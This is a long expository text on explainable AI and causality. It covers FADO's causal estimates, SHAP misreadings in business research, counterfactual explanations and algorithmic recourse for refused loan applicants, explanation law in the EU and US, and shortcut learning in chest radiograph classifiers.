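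As with the runners, FADO averages over the causal models that fit a table, so a different mix of training worlds changes its estimates. If X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, τ is 1.2 if X causes Y and zero if Y causes X. An ideal network trained on both worlds equally often would estimate 0.6, but one trained on the first world nine times out of ten would estimate 1.08. Flaxman and colleagues prove that, given only the table, no method can guarantee a smaller squared error across both worlds than an estimate of 0.6. This averaging may also explain why FADO's estimates for the real causes in the five patterns are too small, two of them by about half.

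The simulated tests favor FADO because the new worlds come from the same eleven families as the training worlds. Flaxman and colleagues also tried a light tunnel, a physical device whose lamps and filters experimenters can set. One of its infrared sensors only registers light and has no effect on the outcome. FADO estimated its effect at 0.92, higher than its estimate for any real cause. FADO's uncertainty about this sensor was high, and across the tests its errors tended to be larger where its uncertainty was larger. But its uncertainty ranges are much too narrow. In linear worlds with normal noise, ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only 39% of the time.

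### A marketing dataset with a leak

Flaxman and colleagues also used a real experiment in which a retailer e-mailed randomly chosen customers about men's merchandise and recorded who visited its website. Comparing these customers with those who got no e-mail shows the e-mail's effect. They added five columns to the records of 42,613 customers: one correlated with the e-mail, three of random numbers, and a leak, which was a copy of the outcome with some noise. The leak is an effect of the outcome, like the prize money.

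A model trained on this table scored 0.998 at telling visitors from non-visitors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP gave the leak 3.67 and the next feature only 0.13. This is correct information about b, and it is useful to a developer, who will see that the leak has spoiled the model and delete the column. A marketer who acted on the top feature would be editing the record of past visits, which would not attract visitors.

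FADO did no better at identifying the cause. It estimated an effect of 1.03 for the leak and −0.01 for the e-mail, although the randomized comparison puts the e-mail's effect at 0.22. In the simulated pattern, FADO had assigned zero effect to a variable caused by the outcome, but it failed to do so here. Its average estimates for leaks were also above zero in tests that combined real features with simulated outcomes, ranging from 0.35 to 1.12, though ordinary regression did worse.

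It did better on 124 real randomized trials without added columns. Its estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, which was built to estimate the effect of one named treatment. Such trials are easier cases because random assignment ensures that the treatment and the outcome have no common cause.

### Explanations as evidence in business research

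Published research contains many inferences like the marketer's. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, the researchers treated explanations of a model as findings about the data, for example as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

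To test how far such readings can be trusted, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between features, the amount of curvature and the number of interactions, each at three levels. For every dataset, they tried several kinds of model, kept the one that predicted best, and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

They scored the explanations in two ways. For direction, they changed one feature, held the others fixed, and checked whether the explanation implied a change in the same direction as the true change in the outcome. The score is the share of checks that agreed. For strength, they ranked the features by importance and compared the ranking with the one they got by applying the same explanation method to the true equations. The score is the rank correlation

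ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of feature j. With five features, swapping two neighbors in the ranking gives 0.9, while swapping the first and the last gives −0.6.

The explanations often looked accurate on average, but the scores varied widely, and some were very poor even when b predicted well. Wang and colleagues conclude that high predictive accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. Correlation between features harmed the explanations most, while curvature and interactions had little practical effect. When features are correlated, models can reach nearly the same accuracy by relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

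This also suggests a check for real data. Researchers can train several models of about equal accuracy and compare their explanations. In the simulations, explanations that agreed with one another tended to match the truth, especially on the ranking of features. Agreement among the models' predictions was less informative.

The check is limited by how Wang and colleagues built their data. They generated the features first and calculated the outcome from them, so no feature was an effect of the outcome or a collider. In the quarry, every model that predicts the load exactly across the full range of trucks has to compute x₁ − x₂. Even if explanations of these models agreed perfectly, it would be wrong to conclude that the scale reading or the truck determines the load. Agreement can show that an explanation doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of model, but it can't show which way the causes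 run. The errors Wang and colleagues found therefore arose in a relatively favorable setting, where changing a feature in the equations could change the outcome.

### Whether to stop explaining models to users

Saleh Afroogh, Haufe and nearly fifty others draw a more radical conclusion in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They think developers should go on analyzing their models, but that the field should give up on explaining black boxes to end-users after the fact. Part of their case is that explanations of models pass for explanations of the world. They sort the possibilities into a table with four cells, which in slightly shortened form reads:

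| | Explanations of the model | Explanations of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | Correctly identifies causes within the model | Correctly identifies causes within the model, but wrongly implies causes in the world |
| Correlations | Wrongly presents correlations within the model as causes | Presents correlations within the model as explanations of the world |

The quarry and runner examples illustrate all four cells. "Entering a higher empty weight lowers the estimate" belongs in the top left, and "heavier trucks carry less stone" belongs in the top right. If b uses only fitness, saying that training contributed 0.4 to its output belongs in the bottom left, and telling a coach on that basis that training improves race scores belongs in the bottom right.

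The table has no cell for a correct explanation of the world, though such explanations exist. In the first of the five patterns, SHAP credited the direct cause, and changing that feature did change the outcome. Even the statement to the coach is true in the world where training produces fitness, although the coach would have no good reason to believe it. The cell is missing partly because Afroogh and colleagues introduce the four cells as types of problem. They also say in the text that stronger claims are justified when there is evidence of causal structure. But the table implies that explanations can only succeed at describing b. Explanations can also be right about the world, though people can't tell which ones are without other evidence.

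Afroogh and colleagues also extend Rudin's point that a perfect e would make the black box unnecessary. They argue that if e is imperfect, somebody needs a third model to explain how e relates to b, then a fourth, and so on without end. This doesn't follow. An incomplete description can be useful to people who know where it fails, and finding that out doesn't have to take a third model. In the bank example, running both the debt rule and b and comparing their answers was enough to show that they agree for seven of the eight kinds of applicant.

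Their empirical evidence is more persuasive. They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. They also cite work in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones. This is good evidence against relying on explanations to protect users from a bad model. It is weaker evidence that explanations do harm, because the 9.1-point drop includes the effect of the biased predictions as well as any effect of the explanations.

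Instead of explanations, they want qualified experts to test and certify a model's outputs, so that users can rely on the experts. They compare this to acetaminophen, which patients have taken safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The comparison doesn't quite fit their proposal, because clinical trials show that acetaminophen works by giving it to some people and not to others, which is an intervention in w, while checking b's predictions against outcomes only measures reliability. A model that predicts race scores from prize money could pass that check. The marketing model could also pass if the experts tested it on other customers from the same table, so they could miss the leak that an explanation of the model exposed.

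Certification is still a better reason to rely on a prediction than a plausible story about it, and it may be enough for a patient who only needs to know whether a diagnosis is likely to be right. It doesn't help people who ask about the model itself. A loan applicant who is refused and learns that experts have certified the bank's model still doesn't know which part of the application led to the refusal, or what to do about it.

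## Advice to a refused loan applicant

Someone who asks a bank what to do after a refusal may get a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argued that people should receive one with every automated decision. In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Most people would take this as advice and start looking for a better-paid job. But nobody can tell from the bank's model alone whether the job would get them the loan.

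### Three aims for one statement

Wachter and colleagues meant these explanations to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to offer recourse, which means showing them what they could change to get a different decision from the same model.

Their definition fits the first aim best. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that certain variables had and the score b returned, then names other values that would have led to a different score if all other variables had stayed the same. It answers the model-model question and requires no knowledge of causes in the world. They compare it to explaining a person's beliefs. If somebody trusts you because you are a Capricorn, they wouldn't trust you if you were a Leo, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

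Because these explanations come from running b itself, some of their defenders say they can't be false. Sullivan replies that they still idealize, since there are usually many of them and somebody has to pick which ones the applicant hears. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, show what can go wrong with an example of a 65-year-old whose loan application a bank refuses. Two statements are true of the bank's model:

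- Retirement: if the applicant had been 5 to 10 years younger, they would have received the loan.
- Debt: if the applicant had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year, they would have received the loan.

In the story, age weighed most heavily in the decision, and the retirement statement describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. That statement explains the refusal well but is useless as advice, since applicants can't change their age. It may also give the applicant grounds for a complaint. In the United States, for instance, federal rules allow lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but not to count it against applicants aged 62 or over. The debt statement describes something the applicant can work on, but someone who hears only that statement won't suspect that age played any part.

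### A raise that may not help

Even if every feature is one the applicant can change, true statements about b can be bad advice. Suppose b approves an application if

income + 2 × savings ≥ 100

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 scores 90, so b refuses. With savings held fixed, 10 more income would have been enough. Anyone with access to b can check this by submitting an application with 50 and 25.

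The applicant has to find a better-paid job, not just submit different numbers, and the job may affect their savings. If each extra unit of income adds k units to savings, it adds 1 + 2k to the score, so the applicant needs 10/(1 + 2k) more units of income.

| Effect of the better-paid job on savings | k | Score after earning 10 more | Extra income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100, approved | 10 |
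| The applicant saves half of the raise | 0.5 | 110, approved | 5 |
| Higher rent and travel costs eat into savings | −0.25 | 95, refused | 20 |

In the last row, the applicant does exactly what the explanation suggested and b refuses again. If k were −0.5 or lower, no raise would be enough, because b counts savings double. But the explanation is equally true in all three rows, since b and the original application are the same in each, so no test of b could reveal which row the applicant is in.

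"With 5 more in savings, you would have received the loan" is also true of b, and it is safer advice. In this example savings don't affect income, so adding 5 to them works in every row.

### From counterfactuals to interventions

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues that a bank that wants to give advice should search for actions instead of altered applications. To find a counterfactual explanation, the bank looks among the applications b would approve for the one closest to the real one. The paper proposes looking for the easiest action after which b would approve, taking into account everything else the action changes.

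They treat an action as an intervention in a structural causal model and work out its effect on one person in three steps. Take the second row of the table and suppose that

savings := 0.5 × income + U

where U stands for everything else that affects this person's savings, such as an inheritance. The first step is to work out U from the application, which gives 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5. The second is to replace the equation for income with the new value, say 45. The third is to recompute savings with the same U, which gives 0.5 × 45 + 5 = 27.5. The score is then 45 + 55 = 100, and b approves. In the third row the equation has −0.25 in place of 0.5, so U is 35, and an income of 50 leaves savings of 22.5.

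Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is in general guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on other features. In the example, savings meet this condition but income doesn't. The applicant in the third row could still follow the explanation by earning 10 more and keeping savings at 25, but would have to find another 2.5 to do so. The explanation leaves out this extra effort because it assumes that holding a feature constant takes none.

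The predicted effect of an action also depends on whether the action adds to a variable or fixes its value. Suppose the applicant who saves half of any raise earns 3 more and also gets a gift of 2. If the gift comes on top of their usual saving, savings rise to 28.5 and the score reaches exactly 100. But a model in which the gift sets savings to 27, whatever the income, would predict a score of only 97. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish these two kinds of intervention. They also separate features people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score.

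They tried their method on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people with negative predictions, following the counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort than following theirs when b was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

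The result had to go in this direction, because their search can also choose the counterfactual advice whenever that works, so it never recommends more effort. They also assumed a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) and estimated its equations by fitting linear regressions to the data. The comparison therefore shows how much effort their advice would save if those equations were right.

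### Advice when nobody knows the equations

Usually nobody knows whether the assumed structural equations are right. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that without the true equations, it is in general impossible to guarantee that an action will work if it affects other features. The paper also shows that even randomized experiments can't always identify those equations.

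To see why, suppose that researchers give a raise of 10 to randomly chosen people with the same income and savings as our applicant. Half of them end up with savings of 30 and half with 22.5. The researchers now know what a raise does to the group, but two sets of equations can both predict this result and still put our applicant in different halves. Using the average is also risky. Average savings of 26.25 give a score of 102.5, which suggests that a raise of 10 is enough, but b would refuse half of these people.

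Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give advice under such uncertainty. Both require a known causal graph and no hidden common causes. The first assumes that everything left out of an equation adds a normally distributed amount. It averages over many possible curves for, say, how savings depend on income, and gets a range of likely results for this applicant. The second makes no assumption about the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action can't affect.

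Both methods then look for the cheapest action that satisfies

average of b's output ≥ 0.5 + m × (standard deviation of b's output)

where b's output is a probability, b approves from 0.5 upwards, and the analyst chooses m. A larger m gives more cautious advice. In our example, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. A raise of 10 gives an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it passes only if m is zero. A raise of 20 passes for any m, because b then approves both halves of the group. But for half of these people, 20 is four times as much as they need.

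Simulated loan applications with seven variables show a similar trade-off. When b was a linear model, advice based on a single linear estimate of the causal equations worked for only 19% of applicants. The first of the two methods worked for all of them and required about 14% more change than advice based on the true equations. The second worked for 93% to 94% and required 37% to 50% more. Advice based on the linear estimate worked for 80% of applicants when b was a neural network and 94% when it was a random forest (a collection of decision trees). All the methods were given the correct causal graph, which a bank would have to get from experts.

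Sullivan thinks this approach might be a successful idealization, because advice that is likely enough to work could satisfy a relaxed version of her demand for a structural causal model.

### Getting approved and becoming a better borrower

So far, advice has counted as successful if b approves the next application. But the bank cares whether the borrower repays. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a favorable output from b, from improvement, a favorable outcome in the world. An action that leads to acceptance without improvement is called gaming. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get past the model but is just as infectious as before.

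The loan applicant could do something similar by borrowing 5 from their parents for the week of the application. Their savings would then be listed as 30, and model b would approve the loan. The applicant would still owe the 5 and would be no more likely to repay the bank. The causal method in *Algorithmic Recourse* wouldn't detect the problem, since its structural causal model covers the features on the application but not repayment.

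König and colleagues add the outcome to the causal model and look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, x is the original application, and γ is the confidence the person wants, for example 95%. Only changes to causes of Y can raise this probability, so the method never recommends treating only a symptom, as cough drops do.

People who improve also need the bank to notice. If the bank's predictions are still accurate after people have acted, the average predicted probability of a good outcome equals γ. Suppose the bank approves anyone above a threshold t, and write η for the share it approves. The people it approves have predictions of at most 1, and the others have predictions of at most t, so

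γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t

Rearranging gives η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the bank approves at least 90%.

Requiring a predictor to stay accurate after applicants act on the advice is demanding. An ideal predictor b meets this requirement, on average over similar people, if they change only causes of the outcome and there are no hidden common causes, because the relation b learned between features and outcome then still holds. That relation breaks down once people change symptoms of the outcome. For advice tailored to one person, guaranteeing accuracy requires a different predictor that also uses their first application and the actions they took since.

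König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. The table covers three of them. The causal and improvement-focused methods had a target confidence of 95%. The refitted models are other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data.

| Data | Advice | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
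| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Causal | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening | Causal | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| Every feature a cause | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
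| Every feature a cause | Causal | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| Every feature a cause | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

In the programming data, b predicts whether somebody is a senior programmer from their education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The advice from the first two methods was to polish a GitHub profile, and b accepted everybody who did, though none of them became better programmers. The advice from the third method was to get a degree or more experience. By the researchers' measure, this took about a hundred times as much effort as the causal advice, but they chose the weights themselves, setting one unit of education or experience at 5 and one contribution to a code project at 0.0001.

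Gaming was impossible in the last dataset, but counterfactual and causal advice still left more than half of the people without improvement. Both methods stopped as soon as b's prediction crossed 50%, so at most about half of the people could be expected to improve.

König and colleagues also say that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance. The table supports a weaker claim. In two of the three datasets, the refitted models rejected between a quarter and two-fifths of the people who had followed such advice. In the Covid data, they accepted nearly all of them, a slightly higher share than among people who had followed the improvement-focused advice.

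Their argument about promises doesn't depend on these figures. If a bank promises a loan to anyone who follows its advice, and the advice doesn't make people better borrowers, the bank has committed itself to loans it expects to go bad. If it makes no promise, applicants may put effort into a change that next year's model doesn't use. They grant that gaming a model may be justified if the model does something morally questionable.

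### A question about both the model and the world

Sullivan treats recourse as a model-world question. In a chapter also from 2024, she and Kasirzadeh classify it as a model-model question because the chapter is about explaining an AI system's behavior, not using the system to explain a phenomenon. Each label describes part of the problem, since the applicant wants a particular output from b but has to get it by changing something in the world.

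An adviser who knew only b's rule could tell the applicant that they are 10 points short, but not whether they need a raise of 5, 10 or 20 to make up the difference. If the adviser knew only that k is −0.25, they could predict that a raise of 10 will leave savings of 22.5, but not whether that is enough. A bank that ignored savings and required an income of 50 would approve the same person after the same raise. Good advice therefore requires knowing both b's decision rule and what causes its inputs, which makes recourse a mixed question.

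Strevens's test gives the same answer. If we are explaining why the model b approves the applicant after a job change, the weight b gives to savings and the job's effect on savings both make a difference. Whether a higher income helps people repay doesn't matter, so the advice would work even if b were quite wrong about borrowers. Recourse in the sense of acceptance therefore requires causal knowledge about the inputs, but not about w, which here is repayment. Improvement does require causal knowledge about w, but b's exact rule matters less for it, as long as the bank's predictions remain accurate.

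The worked example supports Sullivan's claim that a single statement must meet a "considerably higher bar" to serve both understanding and recourse. "You needed 10 more income" is right about b in every row of the first table, but it is the right advice only in the first row. In the second row, 10 is twice the increase needed, and in the third the advice fails. "Earn 5 more" is the right advice in the second row, but it is false as an explanation with savings held fixed, since 45 and 25 score only 95.

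Much of the difficulty comes from putting everything into one simple statement. The bank could write, "Your score was 90 and you needed 100. Each thousand of income adds one point, and each thousand of savings adds two. If you can save half of a raise, earning 5 thousand more will be enough." This serves both aims, and neither part is harder to establish than it would be alone. But it makes the letter longer and reveals b's rule, which banks may want to keep secret. It also works only if the rule is this short.

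The 65-year-old was refused mainly because of age, which no one can change, so a statement of the main reason can't also be advice, however it is worded. Sullivan expects a single explanation to fail at both tasks in such cases. She accepts advice that leaves out the main reason, provided the applicant can tell that it isn't meant as an explanation.

One way to make that clear is to call recourse a recommendation instead of an explanation, as Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien proposed in 2022. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) also separates the two and notes that they require different levels of causal knowledge. The distinction affects how researchers should test their methods. Sullivan points out that several teams have judged recourse methods by how well people understood b's decision boundary, although the methods were supposed to give people something they could do. She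 would ask whether people find the advice feasible. It would also be worth checking how many people who follow the advice get the loan, which the experiments above did only in simulation.

### Choosing among true statements

A bank has a lot of freedom in choosing which counterfactual explanation to give. b would also have approved the applicant with 40 and 25 with 10 more income, with 5 more savings, or with 4 more income and 3 more savings. A complex model can have thousands of such alternatives for a single decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for searching through them to find one that suits a purpose other than understanding. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

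The search can be well-meant, since many researchers want explanations to match recipients' interests, and an applicant may prefer to hear about things they can change. But the same search would let the bank in the retirement example talk about debt to every older customer and give a regulator a different explanation of the same decision. Every statement would be true of b, so the explanations would pass a test of fidelity.

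Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers register their assumptions and selection method in advance and then stick to them, even when the applicant doesn't like the resulting explanation. They think the problem is peculiar to counterfactual methods, which seems too narrow. Changing how quickly the weights fall off in LIME moved debt from the most important feature to the least important, and an analyst could try several settings in the same way.

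### Recourse first or understanding first

Researchers disagree about which statement an applicant should get if they can have only one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020), make the best-known case for recourse. As Sullivan and Kasirzadeh report it, people have plans that span years, and they need reliable knowledge of which steps lead where to carry them out. Someone with recourse can get a decision reversed, both in their actual circumstances and in a range of others. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use "recourse-first" for the view that explanations that provide recourse are ethically preferable. They argue for the opposite view, "understanding-first".

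One of their objections is that recourse shifts responsibility onto the applicant. They imagine a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The tenants ask why it spread so fast. A recourse-style explanation would be that the fire wouldn't have spread if the tenants had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed fountains instead. They could act on that in their next apartment, but it would be an absurd answer to their question.

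Unlike the landlord in the fire example, who had clearly done something wrong, a bank that refuses a loan to somebody who can't afford the repayments may have done nothing wrong. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh agree that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant. But applicants can't tell whether this is true of them unless they know the main reason for the decision, and that favors understanding.

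Critics also object to the assumptions behind recourse. Telling a teacher that an engineer would have received the loan ignores the cost of retraining and the state of the job market. Advice to cut inessential spending assumes a view of what is essential, and some people would include church donations or family gatherings. Methods that estimate how hard each action is usually rely on data about many people, although a further degree is far harder for a single parent than for someone with free evenings.

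On the understanding-first view, an explanation should instead give the core reasons behind b's decision. Unlike advice, it may describe impossible changes, like getting younger, if b's training allowed age to affect its output in that way. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no method for finding these reasons and that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool.

The argument from long-term plans is good, but it doesn't support everything called recourse. A person can plan around advice only if it works when they follow it and still works after the bank updates its model. In the third row of the table, the raise of 10 fails the first condition, and polishing a GitHub profile often failed the second. So the argument supports advice based on causal knowledge, preferably including knowledge about repayment, but gives little support to counterfactual explanations that a bank merely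 restricts to changeable features.

Understanding also has a practical benefit that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't mention. Applicants often know more than the bank about their own circumstances. Our applicant may know that the better job is in a city with higher rents, and that each extra thousand of income would reduce their savings by 250. They can work out that they need 20 more if the bank tells them its rule and their score, but not if it only tells them to earn 10 more. A model made of thousands of decision trees has no rule that anyone could use in this way, so the bank would have to give advice or a simplified e with all its errors.

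In practice the two sides differ little. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't object to giving people recourse, but they want every decision to come with an explanation aimed at understanding, and any advice beyond that to be called a recommendation.

### What the law asks for

European and American law mostly requires reasons for a refusal. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice found a right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (case C-203/22), although Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the regulation contained no legally binding one. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, partly so that she could contest the decision. A complex formula would not be enough.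 The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation of the model.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. People whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the organization using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends, to as late as December 2027, so applicants should check the amended Act before relying on the article.

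In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to send refused applicants an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must be factors that the lender considered or scored, and "you did not reach the required score" is not sufficient. According to the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

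None of these rules requires a lender to find out what would happen if the applicant acted on the reasons. After a notice that correctly gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant in the third row could take a better-paid job and be refused again.

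## Chest radiographs and the step from model to disease

A bank's model makes the decision that the applicant asks about, but a model that reads chest radiographs only predicts whether a disease is already present. Patients and doctors want to know about the lungs (w). An explanation of the model (b) helps them if it tells them something about the lungs or about whether to trust b. A case from the first year of COVID-19 shows that an explanation can help them judge whether to trust b without telling them anything about the lungs.

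### Networks that recognized where an image came from

In 2020 several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

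Few radiographs of COVID-19 patients were available, so the teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset the same way. Its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, and its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, therefore distinguished the positive images from the negative ones. In an article by the Allen School (2021), where the researchers work, Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and says it lets a system recognize datasets without learning anything about the disease. Their second dataset looked safer because all of its images came from one region of Spain. Its 96,270 negatives came from one hospital and its 1,596 positives from several.

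DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, already trained to classify everyday photographs, on each dataset. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On new images from the sources used in its training, each network had an AUC above 0.99. On the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

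The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks might have been less prone to shortcuts, but their performance dropped as much. Images in journals might also show unusually clear cases. The researchers therefore relabeled the Spanish images and counted only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

A similar problem was already known from work on pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) combined images from two hospital systems with very different rates of the disease. Ranking patients only by the average rate in their hospital system, ignoring what the images showed of the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

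### What the maps showed

To find out what their networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which give every pixel a number for its contribution to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, takes a reference image x′ from the negative training images, blends it step by step into the patient's image x, and tracks how strongly b responds to each pixel on the way:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂b(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

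The average runs over many reference images and over α from 0 (only the reference) to 1 (only the patient). A pixel gets a large value if it differs from the references and b is sensitive to it. If b were linear, the derivative would equal the coefficient βᵢ everywhere and the formula would reduce to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the interventional Shapley value.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted laterality markers (letters that show the patient's left or right side), arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

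A saliency map can be wrong about b, so the researchers tested this one by swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's output is in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The swap raised the output for the negative image from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to an even chance. It lowered the output for the positive image from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of 98.8%, so the marker was not the only thing b used. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's output more.

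They tested the patient's position in the same way. Shoulders tended to appear nearer the top of the frame in positive images, and moving the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners raised its log odds by about 6.5.

These maps described b largely correctly, though they would be absurd as an account of the disease, since a letter on the film doesn't cause COVID-19. That accuracy about b made them useful. An explanation that highlighted only the lungs, as a doctor might have expected, would have made the network look sound.

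The tests on outside images had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped to identify it. The maps also pointed to a shortcut those tests would miss, the patient's position. The difference in position between sick and healthy patients was similar in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep this part of its performance on outside images. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, because half was lost on outside images and some of the rest came from shortcuts that carried over. They did not measure the share directly.

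Someone who looked at the maps without knowing any radiology could not have seen any of this, because a map highlights a letter and a patch of lung in the same colors. Dartmouth Health describes a more extreme case, in which models predicted from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. We know enough about knees and beer to suspect that the models were using differences between clinics and machines, so nobody took the result as a discovery about knees.

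The COVID-19 networks probably did little direct harm. According to the Allen School, doctors rarely or never used such models in clinical practice, partly because they usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

### Shortcuts in newer models

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) calls shortcut learning an essential open problem in medical image classification. One of the best-known shortcuts is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Because the drain comes after the diagnosis, a model that relies on it finds patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

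In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They found a much smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812, when they trained a simple classifier on the features of MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from both images and medical text. They still saw signs of a drain shortcut in MedCLIP's later layers. But the drain labels were unreliable, and three of the five images they checked that were labeled as having no drain had one.

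Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out parts of chest radiographs in *Mask of Truth*. Networks trained on whole radiographs did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions tested. Even networks that never saw the rectangle around the lungs reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and X-ray direction. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

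The same researchers found a subtler problem with photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from how much of the optic disc is taken up by a hollow in it called the cup. SHAP highlighted the disc, as one would hope, but further tests suggested that the network might be using the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself. A saliency map shows which part of an image affects b's output, and features as different as cup size and disc size can be in the same part.

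Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, edited real radiographs to add one disease at a time. All the existing models they tested then gave higher scores to other diseases as well. Even the model least prone to this, Ark+, moved images up by 20 to 58 percentile points for every other condition when the editor added a lung mass. Some of these increases may be correct. For most of the diseases added, radiologists who checked the edited images saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of cases. We need to know which diseases really occur together before we can call a response a shortcut, and we can't learn that from the model.

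Training on the edited images made a network more accurate and mostly removed these responses. But each edit had targeted only one disease, and the retrained network learned a new shortcut from these images. It tended to underestimate a second disease when a first was present.

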